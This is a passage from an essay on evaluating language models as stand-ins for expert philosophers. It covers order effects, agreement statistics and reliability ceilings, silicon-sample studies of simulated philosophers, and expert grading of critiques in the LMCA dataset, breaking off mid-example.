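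Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a programme certain to save 200 of 800 people from a disease and one with a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Of the philosophers, 79 per cent preferred the gamble when the outcomes of this or a similar choice were described as deaths, compared with 32 per cent when the same outcomes were described as lives saved.

These cases are unusually sensitive to order, however. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey also found a strong order effect for the trolley problem. Among those who chose a side, 89 per cent supported switching in one order and 78 per cent in the other. But the survey found no reliable effect in any of the nine other pairs of related questions that its organisers had picked to check. Philosophers' views on moral principles may also be steadier than their verdicts on cases. In 2012 the order of the cases had changed how many philosophers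 accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. In 2015 the order made no detectable difference, with 59 per cent accepting the doctrine in one order and 62 per cent in the other.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. By the stricter of their two statistical criteria, one kind influenced the philosophers and two influenced the laypeople. They think philosophers have an advantage in some cases, but that nobody can tell which cases without empirical evidence.

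A tester can partly solve this problem by giving each panel member the questions in a different random order. If everyone reads about pushing first, the panel will more often treat the two acts as equivalent, and a model that distinguishes them will lose marks because of the question order.

### Expertise in analysing cases

Many philosophers would reply that their expertise does not lie in snap verdicts on isolated cases. Kauppinen argues in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that philosophers use such cases to test principles, and compare each case with others as they do so. Suppose a trolley is heading towards five people and can be turned onto a side track that loops back towards them, where it will stop only because it hits a large man. Turning it would use his death as a means, so the doctrine of double effect forbids it. Yet many people think turning it is permissible, which is a reason to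 doubt the doctrine. A philosopher may then revise the doctrine or reject the verdict, and others will criticise whichever choice she makes. An experiment that only asks for a rating of each case does not record this testing, revision and criticism.

Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, thinks that superior intuition about cases is largely a myth, but also that philosophers typically argue for their verdicts and always should. One reason to doubt their intuitions is that philosophers, unlike experts in many other fields, get no clear and immediate feedback when they are wrong. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* reports another reason for doubt. Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel followed philosophy undergraduates at the University of Warsaw for three and a half years, and concluded that the students' verdicts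 on famous cases differed from other people's because the students had learned the standard interpretations.

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini objects that the experiments were unfair because philosophers, unlike laypeople, already know the trolley problem, so the two groups are not performing the same task. Buckwalter replies in *Comment on “How not to test for philosophical expertise”* that Rini has no evidence for the psychological claims her objection needs.

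Even if Kauppinen and Horvath are right about where philosophers' expertise lies, the order experiments don't show that philosophers' analyses are any more stable than their first reactions, which would need a separate test. Their argument does support using the panel differently, by asking for judgements about arguments, with reasons, and giving people time to compare cases. The Warsaw result is also a reason to be cautious about agreement, because experts who learned the same interpretation from the same textbooks will agree with one another, and so may a model trained on those textbooks.

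### How well philosophers predict each other

To judge how well a model predicts what philosophers think, a tester needs to know how well a philosopher would predict it. The organisers of the 2009 survey measured this with a metasurvey, in which respondents estimated how their colleagues had answered. The respondents included 216 philosophers from the 99 leading departments that the survey covered.

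With "other" answers removed, the philosophers' average estimate of their colleagues' views was wrong by 14.8 percentage points. They expected 68 per cent of their colleagues to say that aesthetic value is subjective, but only 46 per cent did. They expected 67 per cent to be scientific realists, and 87 per cent were. They also thought consequentialism was more popular than deontology, but deontology was more popular.

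On Newcomb's problem, the philosophers' average estimate of the share choosing two boxes was 60.0 per cent, and the actual share was 59.6. Individual estimates were wrong by 15.7 points on average, but the errors happened to cancel out. Across the 40 answers for which the organisers gave figures, averaging everyone's estimates before measuring the error reduces the typical error from about 15 points to about 9. A model can therefore be more accurate than a typical philosopher but less accurate than the average of a group of them.

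The typical philosopher is also easy to beat. On the 21 questions with two options, the philosophers were wrong by 16.5 points on average, slightly less than the 17.4 points for someone who guessed an even split on each question.

This is still the fair human baseline, because the realistic alternative to asking a model what philosophers think is usually to ask a philosopher. A model that is wrong by 10 points would still be more accurate than a colleague. The comparison is fair only if the model estimates the same percentages, with "other" answers treated in the same way, and, like the philosophers, has not seen the results. The safest comparison would have both predict a new survey.

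Effort is another possible difference. Bourget and Chalmers say in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that they considered a prize for the most accurate respondent but decided against it because it might encourage people to guess when they had no idea. With a prize, philosophers might have thought harder and done better.

### Four measures of agreement

For ratings, the human baseline is inter-rater agreement, which is how closely experts agree when they judge the same items independently. Different ways of measuring it can give very different results. Suppose two experts mark three essays from 1 to 5. Expert A gives 1, 3 and 5, and expert B gives 2, 3 and 4.

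| Measure | Result | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 33% | How often the marks are identical |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | The same, after allowing for chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.83 | How far apart the marks are, compared with chance |
| Correlation | 1.00 | Whether the marks rise and fall together |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, which here is one essay in three. It favours raters who always give the most popular answer. Two philosophers picked at random from the 2020 survey would give the same kind of answer to Newcomb's problem about 34 per cent of the time (0.39² + 0.31² + 0.30²). A program that always answered "two boxes" would agree with a random philosopher 39 per cent of the time, so it would seem to agree with philosophers more than they agree with each other.

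*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each answer. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the chance agreement, kappa is (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). The only mark both experts use is 3, which each gives a third of the time, so *c* is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Since *p* is 1/3, kappa is (1/3 − 1/9) ÷ (8/9) = 0.25.

The correction matters most when one answer is very common. Suppose two experts judge the same 100 objections. Each accepts 90, and they give the same verdict on 84. Chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.11. If each had accepted 50, the same 84 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

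Basic kappa treats marks of 4 and 5 as no closer than marks of 1 and 5. *Krippendorff's alpha* can take account of how far apart the marks are. It is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), where disagreement between numerical marks is usually their squared difference. The experts' squared differences on the three essays are 1, 0 and 1, an average of 2/3. The average across every possible pair of the six marks is 4, so alpha is 1 − (2/3 ÷ 4) = 0.83. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when experts leave questions blank.

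*Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line. Here it is perfect, because every time A's mark goes up by two, B's goes up by one. It would stay perfect if B raised every essay's mark by one. A model judge whose marks have a high correlation with the experts' marks ranks arguments much as they do, but it may still be far more lenient, like the model that accepted twice as many counterexamples as human experts did. If the marks decide who passes, the tester should also report alpha or kappa.

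### The ceiling

If experts agree only moderately with one another, no model can agree perfectly with all of them. The *ceiling* is the best score a model could get, given the noise in the experts' ratings.

To derive it, suppose that each expert's rating is the sum of a part shared by all the experts and a part specific to that expert. Scale each expert's ratings to have a variance of 1, and assume that the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another and with the shared part. The correlation between two experts then equals the variance of the shared part. If the correlation is 0.6, the shared part has a variance of 0.6 and each expert's specific part has a variance of 0.4.

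Averaging the ratings of *k* experts leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the rest by *k*. The *reliability* of the average is the fraction of its variance that comes from the shared part:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/*k*) = 0.6*k* ÷ (1 + 0.6(*k* − 1))

With four experts, the reliability of their average rating is 2.4 ÷ 2.8 = 0.857. A perfect judge, whose ratings are exactly the part the experts share, would correlate with that average at the square root of its reliability, or about 0.93. The same judge would correlate with a single expert at only √0.6, or about 0.77.

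| Experts in the average | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

A model that correlates at 0.75 with one expert therefore has little room to improve, but one that correlates at 0.75 with the average of eight experts has plenty.

Under the same assumptions, one expert's ratings should correlate at about 0.72 with the average of four others, so a model that reaches 0.80 against that average agrees with the four more closely than a typical colleague does. The expert must not be one of the four. If she were, her correlation would rise to 0.84 because her ratings would be partly compared with themselves, and the model would appear to agree less closely than she does.

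The derivation's weak point is its assumption that experts' own parts are unrelated noise. If the experts all read the cases in the same order and that order swayed them in the same direction, the bias becomes part of what they share. Adding more experts won't remove it, and the "perfect" judge will reproduce it.

Experts' disagreements may also be stable. A committed one-boxer and a committed two-boxer on Newcomb's problem have settled views, and the average of their ratings represents a view that neither holds. A model given an expert's commitments could predict her ratings better than the ceiling of 0.77 allows. A tester can estimate how much of the disagreement is noise by giving some experts the same items again a few weeks later. If each expert's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.9 while different experts' ratings correlate at 0.6, most of the disagreement is stable.

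### Running the panel

When experts correlate at 0.6, going from one rater to four raises the ceiling from 0.77 to 0.93, but going from four to eight raises it only to 0.96. Three to five raters per item is therefore often sensible, and beyond that it is usually better to use the experts' time on more items. With only 50 items, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75, which makes the estimate of the ceiling imprecise too. A study of how opinion divides needs far more people, since four philosophers can't represent a 39 to 31 split.

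Experts should make their first ratings alone, without seeing their colleagues' marks or knowing which texts came from a model. If a respected panel member announces a mark first and the others drift towards it, their agreement will rise without their judgement improving, and the calculated ceiling will be too high.

The experts should discuss their ratings only after each has rated independently. Discussion can reveal that someone misread a premise or that two people understood the scale differently, and if Kauppinen is right, responding to criticism is a large part of what philosophers are good at. The revised ratings may well be the better standard for judging a model, but they are no longer independent, so the tester should keep both sets and calculate the experts' agreement from the first.

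When discussion doesn't resolve a disagreement, the tester should record each expert's rating and reasons, not just the average. Suppose two experts rate an argument for one-boxing 5 out of 5 and two rate it 1. A model that rates it 3 will match the average exactly, although all four experts would say the rating was wrong.

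## Testing whether a model reproduces the range of expert opinion

A model that stands in for a group of philosophers has to match more than their average answer. Its answers should vary about as much as theirs do, and its simulated philosophers should hold the same combinations of views as real philosophers of the same sort. Researchers test this by comparing a silicon sample, which is a set of simulated respondents, with the real people.

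### From voters to philosophers

The method dates from 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short descriptions of American survey respondents and had it answer as them. The answers reproduced many of the links between people's backgrounds, attitudes and votes. Park and colleagues then built simulated people from interviews with 1,052 Americans. The simulated people matched the interviewees' survey answers 85 per cent as well as the interviewees themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Survey companies such as Qualtrics and VeraSight have since begun testing panels of simulated respondents.

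Wang and colleagues, however, found that models portrayed members of the same identity group as too alike and exaggerated stereotypes about them. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) found that simulated Americans liked too many kinds of art and culture, and that the relations between their tastes were badly distorted.

Most of this work concerned the general public and familiar topics. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) applied the method to professional philosophers, who disagree widely.

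### Building a simulated philosopher

Shi and Haupt took the profiles of 277 philosophers from PhilPeople, a website where philosophers list their specialisms and can display their answers to the PhilPapers survey. For each philosopher, they wrote a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as that person. The prompt gives the philosopher's university, where and when they got their PhD, up to five areas of specialisation and up to eight areas of interest, but not their name or any of their views.

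The model then gets a survey question with a list of permitted answers, such as accepting or leaning against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Each prompt contains only one question, so when the model answers a question about God, the prompt doesn't include its earlier answer about the mind.

To compare the answers, the researchers turn them into numbers: 0 for rejecting a view, 0.25 for leaning against it, 0.5 for being agnostic, 0.75 for leaning towards it and 1 for accepting it. When a question has more than two options, they score answers on only one.

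Once answers are expressed as numbers, a tester can compare the personas' averages, variances and correlations with those of the philosophers. Suppose five philosophers lean towards a view (0.75) and five lean against it (0.25). Their average is 0.5 and their variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 0.0625. Ten agnostic personas would have the same average but a variance of zero, so comparing averages alone would miss the difference. Correlations can link a person's background to a view, such as specialising in metaphysics and being a realist about it, or link two views, such as physicalism and atheism.

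### What the simulated philosophers got wrong

Shi and Haupt tested six models and a version of one that they had trained further on philosophers' answers. All seven gave less varied answers than the philosophers did.

| | Variance per question | Strongest link between a background and a view |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
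| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the most varied answers, gave the same answer for every persona on ten of the 100 questions. On their project page, Shi and Haupt use a slightly different rule to choose which option to follow, and get 0.071 for the philosophers and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models. The philosophers' figure is higher under both codings, though the size of the gap changes.

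The models' standard deviations, which are the square roots of these variances, were roughly 65 to 83 per cent of the human ones. Simulations of the general public have preserved much less of the spread. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated respondents kept only 23 to 24 per cent of the human standard deviation on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and moral attitudes.

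The answers varied too little overall, but some depended far too much on the persona's specialism. The strongest link that Shi and Haupt report from the full 2020 survey is 0.29, between specialising in metaphysics and accepting "heavyweight" realism. GPT-5.1's answers showed a link of 0.93 between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is essentially a living organism. Nearly all the personas specialising in that field held the view, and almost no others did.

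The largest human correlation in the smaller sample, 0.57, is probably mostly noise. Questions averaged about 53 human answers each, and Shi and Haupt calculated around 9,000 correlations. With that many correlations from samples that small, the largest would be about 0.5 by chance alone. The models' samples were bigger, so chance can't account for their 0.93.

Shi and Haupt sort these links by whether real specialists show them too. Philosophers of religion, for example, are much more likely than others to favour theism, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this link at 0.88. The models exaggerated other links. In the 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but in the models' answers they were 69 points more likely.

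A third group seems to have no basis. In the 2020 survey, philosophers of biology showed no significant tendency to favour the biological view of personal identity, yet four of the models gave them an average lead of 43 points. The models may be matching the word "biology" to the word "biological". GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also strongly linked specialising in logic to logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic.

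The models' disagreements were also simpler than the philosophers'. Shi and Haupt used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of disagreement. If people's views on physicalism, God and free will tend to vary together, a single component can summarise much of their disagreement. The six largest components accounted for 22.4 per cent of the variation among the philosophers and 28 to 34 per cent among the models.

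The main divisions in the models' answers also differed from those in the philosophers' answers. The philosophers' largest component combined questions from logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind. GPT-4o's was mostly about the mind, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about consciousness and arguments for God. On average, a human component and the model's corresponding component shared fewer than one of their five most important questions.

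On the scale from 0 to 1, the models' typical error was 0.19 in the philosophy of science and 0.37 in the philosophy of religion. On individual questions, it ranged from 0.11 on whether other minds exist to 0.49 on immortality. Shi and Haupt suggest that models do well where the profession agrees and badly where personal conviction matters. But large errors are hard to avoid wherever philosophers are divided. Philosophers' answers on arguments for theism had a variance of 0.17, so someone who guessed the average for every philosopher would typically be wrong by √0.17, or 0.41. The models did only slightly worse, with an error of 0.45. The exact ranking of fields is also uncertain, because the seven models' separate figures for applied ethics average 0.37, while the overall figure for that field is 0.27.

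Further training had mixed results. Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer each of 3,434 real answers from philosophers to its opposite. Afterwards, the overall distribution of correlations between questions was 60 per cent closer to the human one by their main measure. However, the model was hardly better at reproducing which particular questions were correlated, and its answers became less varied. It now gave every persona the same answer on 15 questions. This kind of training rewards a model for choosing one side, so it isn't surprising that minority views became rarer.

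### The likeliest answer

Shi and Haupt conclude that the models apply stereotypes instead of reproducing how specialists differ. But they ran every model at temperature 0 to keep random variation out of the results. At that setting, a model gives its most likely answer, which can look like a stereotype even when the model assigns the right probability to each possible answer.

Suppose that half of a group of philosophers specialise in some subject, and that 60 per cent of the specialists and 40 per cent of the others hold a certain view. Suppose also that a model's probabilities match these figures. If a tester asks the model whether it holds the view, its most likely answer is yes when answering as a specialist and no when answering as anyone else.

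| | Specialists who hold the view | Others who hold the view | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real philosophers | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |
| Personas giving their likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

For a yes-or-no view, the correlation is the gap between the two groups multiplied by √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ (*v*(1 − *v*))), where *s* is the share of people who are specialists and *v* is the share who hold the view. Here both shares are a half, so the square root is 1 and the correlation equals the gap of 0.2. Taking the model's most likely answer for each person raises both the gap and the correlation to 1, even though its probabilities for each person are accurate.

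The same mechanism can reduce the variance. If only 10 per cent of the philosophers are specialists, 42 per cent of the whole group hold the view and the variance is 0.24. When every persona gives its most likely answer, only the specialists, 10 per cent of the group, hold it, and the variance falls to 0.09.

Giving each persona its most likely answer can also hide a real link between background and views. If 90 per cent of specialists and 60 per cent of others hold a view, every persona will hold it. So we should expect a few very large correlations, and other questions on which all the personas agree, which is roughly what Shi and Haupt found. The average size of all the correlations they calculated between backgrounds and views was 0.08 to 0.09 in the models and 0.10 in the human sample, although more of the human figure is noise.

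For example, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion favour theism, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. A model with the exact figures for both groups would label every philosopher of religion a theist and everyone else an atheist. The correlation between specialising in philosophy of religion and accepting theism would then be 1.0, and GPT-5.1's was 0.88. The real correlation is much lower, though probably above 0.29, which Shi and Haupt give as the survey's maximum. Even if philosophers of religion were only 5 per cent of respondents, these percentages would give a correlation of 0.33.

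Some of the findings are harder to explain this way. If specialists are no more likely than others to hold a view, a model that has learned this should not answer differently for them. The link between the philosophy of biology and the biological view therefore looks like a real mistake. Mistral 7B's rate of "agnostic" answers, 54 per cent, also looks like one, since agnosticism is seldom the most common answer among philosophers.

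The clearest candidates are effects with the wrong sign. In the human sample, philosophers of biology were 4 points more likely than others to favour the psychological view of personal identity, on which memory and other mental connections make someone the same person over time. In three of the models, they were 66 points less likely on average. With only two options, giving each group's most likely answer could not cause such a reversal, because if most of the others favour a view and an even larger share of specialists do, that view is the most likely answer for both groups.

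With three or more options, a reversal is possible. Suppose 34 per cent of non-specialists favour the psychological view and 30 per cent the biological one, while among specialists the figures are 38 and 41 per cent. Specialists favour both views more than non-specialists do, but their most likely answer is the biological view, while that of non-specialists is the psychological one. This can happen only if the two views are nearly level among non-specialists. In the PhilPapers survey the psychological view is far ahead, so the reversal probably reflects a false belief. However, the human data are very weak, because the sample had fewer than five specialists in either of the subjects that Shi and Haupt single out for unsupported effects.

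Shi and Haupt first wrote that specialist effects partly drove the loss of variety. In the abstract of the April 2026 version of *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, they make the slightly more cautious claim that the two are associated.

### Asking for percentages instead

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that raising the temperature probably wouldn't be enough to make a persona with a 60 per cent chance of holding a view give the other answer four times in ten. Shi and Haupt leave this remedy to future work.

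GPT-4o answered the same question with the same persona 50 times at temperature 1, which should allow the answers to vary. For 57 per cent of the combinations of persona and question tested, the answer never changed. The model did no better on simpler tasks. When asked to choose A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with a probability of 30 per cent, it chose A all 200 times. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 per cent of cases.

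Yet the model could state the probabilities even though its sampled answers didn't follow them. Jang and colleagues compared two ways of estimating Americans' answers to 100 opinion questions. When they combined the answers of 100 personas, about 46 per cent of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. When they asked the model what percentage of people would give each answer, the figure fell to 22 per cent. In the model families they compared, training a model to follow instructions made the sampling problem worse even without human feedback, so training on human feedback is not the only cause of the narrower range of answers.

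A tester could ask a model what percentage of philosophers of biology hold the biological view and what percentage of other philosophers do. If the true figures are 60% and 40% and the model's estimates match them, the persona method is at fault. If the model instead estimates 95% and 10%, its own estimates reflect the stereotype. The tester can then compare the model's errors with those of philosophers, who were off by about 15 percentage points when they estimated their colleagues' views.

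Some uses, such as trying out a questionnaire, need individual simulated respondents rather than percentages. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly vary the wording of the question and the order of the options each time, which reduced the error by 21 per cent at no extra cost. But a persona whose answer changes with the order of the options is a poor model of why philosophers disagree, even if the totals are more accurate.

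### The missing answers

The human data in Shi and Haupt's comparison also have a weakness, because the average philosopher in the sample had answered 19 of the 100 questions, leaving 81 per cent of the answers missing.

This matters most for the correlations between questions. If the answers were spread evenly, only about ten philosophers would have answered both questions in any pair (277 × 0.19 × 0.19). The overlap would be larger if a few people answered nearly everything, but many pairs would still have few respondents. A correlation based on ten people has a standard error of about 0.33, so a true correlation of 0.2 could easily appear as −0.1 or 0.5.

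A perfect model would therefore get a poor score too. If the true correlations between pairs of questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the reliability of the human figures is 0.15² ÷ (0.15² + 0.33²), or 0.17, and the ceiling on a model's score is √0.17, or about 0.41. When Shi and Haupt compared the models' correlations between questions with the philosophers', the models scored between 0.04 and 0.16. Those scores are low even against a ceiling of 0.41, but they are much weaker evidence against the models than they would be if the ceiling were 1.

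The component analysis uses the same noisy correlations. Shi and Haupt twice list the five questions that matter most to the philosophers' largest component, and the two lists share only two questions. A model's failure to match that component is therefore weak evidence against the model.

Missing answers are less of a problem for the variance, since 53 answers per question is enough for a reasonable estimate when averaged over 100 questions. But the philosophers who answered may not be typical, because philosophers tend to skip questions they haven't thought about, and those who have thought about a question may hold stronger views on it. The models had to answer for every philosopher, including those who would have skipped the question.

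Many of the models' answers are missing too, though Shi and Haupt are inconsistent about how many, putting the share at 30 to 64 per cent in one place and calling it minimal in another. The simplest check would be to recalculate the variances using only the cases where the philosopher and the persona both answered. A better check, which Shi and Haupt name as a next step, would use the individual records of the full 2020 survey. It would also correct for the over-representation of North Americans, who make up 74 per cent of their sample but 50 per cent of the full survey.

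### Close averages and narrow spreads

In an earlier study, *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) came to a much more favourable conclusion. They simulated 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had taken a survey on scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science tells us what the world is really like. The main opposing view, instrumentalism, treats theories as tools for prediction. Respondents rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right).

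The physicists' personas included their field, their years in research and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied. The philosophers' personas included their position in the realism debate, which made the task easier. The main model, GPT-3.5-turbo, came out before the survey results did, so it can't have memorised them.

The personas' average rating for each statement was close to the human average, typically differing by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano did about equally well on the physicists. The largest difference was 25 points, on whether general relativity is merely a useful tool. Like the human physicists, the physicist personas were more realist than their philosopher of science counterparts, but by a smaller margin.

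This is compatible with Shi and Haupt's seemingly opposite result, because a model can match a divided group's average by giving a middling answer for every member. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera found something like this. The personas' ratings clustered in the middle of the scale, while the humans' were spread across it or piled up at one end. The standard deviation of the humans' ratings was larger by about 15 points for physicists and 12 for philosophers.

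The answer format may explain why the models matched the experts' averages better in one study than in the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model can express a 60 per cent leaning by answering 60. If it has to accept or reject a view instead, taking its most likely answer turns 60 per cent support into 100 per cent. Nobody has yet tested both formats on the same philosophers.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest that an observer would struggle to tell the two populations apart because the ranges of their answers overlap on every statement. But the human ratings were so spread out that almost any moderate answer would fall within their range. An observer who saw all the ratings, rather than the averages, could distinguish the population clustered in the middle from the one divided across the scale.

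They also found that the personas were more coherent than the humans and less realist, by 8 points for physicists and 6 for philosophers. The narrower spread may partly explain both differences. Many of the humans gave realist statements very high ratings, so moving everyone's ratings towards the middle makes a group look less realist.

The coherence score has a similar problem. It is 50 minus the standard deviation of a respondent's ratings, after reversing the ratings of instrumentalist statements. A persona that rates everything 50 has a standard deviation of zero and gets the top score, although it has no view. A committed realist whose adjusted ratings are 100 for two-thirds of the statements and 50 for the rest gets only 26. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera remark, as a deliberate provocation, that greater coherence might make machines the better philosophers, but it might equally mean that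 the machines gave noncommittal answers.

### Combinations of views

A silicon sample could match the percentage of experts who give each answer but combine those answers in ways the real experts don't. Suppose that half the philosophers on a panel are theists who believe in libertarian free will, which requires that our choices are not determined, and half are atheists who reject it. If a simulation gets each percentage right but combines the answers at random, about a quarter of its philosophers will be atheists who believe in libertarian free will, a combination that nobody on the panel holds.

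To detect this, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compare whole sets of answers. They match each real person to the simulated person with the most similar answers and measure the distance between the two. They then divide the distance within which 95 per cent of the real people have a match by the equivalent distance among the real people. A result of 1 means the simulation represents people about as well as another human sample would, and a higher result means it leaves some of them without a close match.

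They tested six models on 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans. In the main comparison, where lower scores mean more realistic simulated people, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an election survey. Drawing each answer at random in the correct proportions, independently of the person's other answers, produced more realistic people than the models did, scoring 1.16 and 1.25.

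The random method had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko gave it the true percentages. When they corrected the models' percentages too, the models did slightly better than the random method. Larger models and longer prompts also sometimes helped. But in every setting the researchers tried, the models did worse than a standard statistical method that uses the true percentages and the correlations between pairs of questions.

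*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) is more hopeful about language models. It acknowledges that statistical methods predict better than language models when researchers have real answers to learn from, but notes that language models can simulate a new population without any. It also suggests that language models may be preferable when the variety within a population matters more than accuracy about individuals. That suggestion would need to be tested on experts before anyone relied on it for them, because the simulated philosophers varied much less than real ones.

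Kumagae and Kaneko's measure would work well for philosophy, because philosophical positions are largely combinations of views. It would require a panel whose members had each answered most of the questions, which Shi and Haupt's sample can't provide.

### Models' own answers

In all these tests, the model answers as somebody else. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, instead gave the 2020 PhilPapers Survey to a variety of models to find out their own answers. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that he found most models often agree with one another on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised him, because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having different outlooks. The models also showed a stronger preference than philosophers for vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat.

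A smaller exercise on the forum LessWrong, *llms views on philosophy 2026* (2026), asked each model the questions five times. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, took one box in Newcomb's problem every time, although more philosophers favour taking two. Across all the models, 90 per cent of answers were that there is a hard problem of consciousness (a special difficulty in explaining why we have experiences at all), compared with 62 per cent among philosophers.

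These surveys show what view a user is likely to get when asking a model for its own opinion. They don't test whether the model can predict philosophers' opinions, since it could recommend one box every time and still correctly report that more philosophers choose two. Agreement across five runs of one model shows only that its answer to that prompt is stable, so the runs can't be treated like the answers of five philosophers. Freeborn hesitates to call the answers beliefs, because models often play a role that the prompt suggests and may change their answers when pressed in conversation.

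## Testing whether a model judges arguments as experts do

Philosophers who disagree about a conclusion may still agree on how good an argument for it is. So a tester can ask experts and a model to grade the same arguments, then compare their grades.

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments for this purpose. They now call it LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each item pairs a *position* (a statement or argument of any length) with a *critique* (an attempt to refute it). In September 2025 the dataset had 951 critiques of 442 positions on decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, AI safety, politics and other subjects. Most positions came from books, magazines, blogs and forums, and language models wrote about half the critiques.

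Experts need to see the position because a critique may miss what it claims or repeat a point it has already answered.

### Seven ratings

Experts mark each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The two most important, centrality and strength, have fairly exact meanings. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Suppose the position is that Z is 75 per cent likely, because X and Y are independent, each is 50 per cent likely, and either would make Z true. Refuting X lowers the probability of Z to 50 per cent, a drop of a third, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about 1/3.

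Multiplying strength by centrality gives the extent to which the critique refutes the whole position. If the product is 0.25, a reader who was entirely convinced of the position should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. This imagined reader helps experts with opposite views agree on a mark, because they all estimate the critique's effect on that reader rather than on themselves.

Appeals to authority get no credit. For example, a critique of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, gets a strength of 0 if it only points out that most philosophers reject dualism. A model that had memorized the PhilPapers results would therefore get no credit for arguing from them.

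One of the positions claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The position is that both premises are purely descriptive, since one is about what Aunt Dahlia believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's belief, and someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. Three experts scored the critique near zero, but Claude Opus 4, released by Anthropic in 2025, gave it 0.9.

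| Dimension | What it measures | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it means | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
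| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

A better critique in the dataset targets the second premise. The argument works only if that premise implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do, and that is a moral claim. The same experts gave this critique scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

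Opus 4 came close to identifying the problem. In its written reasoning, it noted that the first premise is grammatically a description, but then said that the premise smuggles in moral content through the belief it describes. Philosophers often object that an argument smuggles in its conclusion, and the objection is often good, so the model may have recognised it without checking whether it worked here. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

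### Scoring the model's marks

Cooper and colleagues score a model mainly on whether it ranks critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert. Their *weighted pairwise ranking error* assigns a loss to every pair of critiques of a position. The loss is zero if the model and the expert agree on which critique is better, the gap between the expert's two marks if they disagree, and half that gap if the model gives both critiques the same mark. The error for a position is the average loss per pair, and the model's score is the average error across positions.

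Suppose an expert gives critiques A, B and C overall marks of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Pair | Gap between the expert's marks | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | Reversed | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.8 | Correct | 0 |
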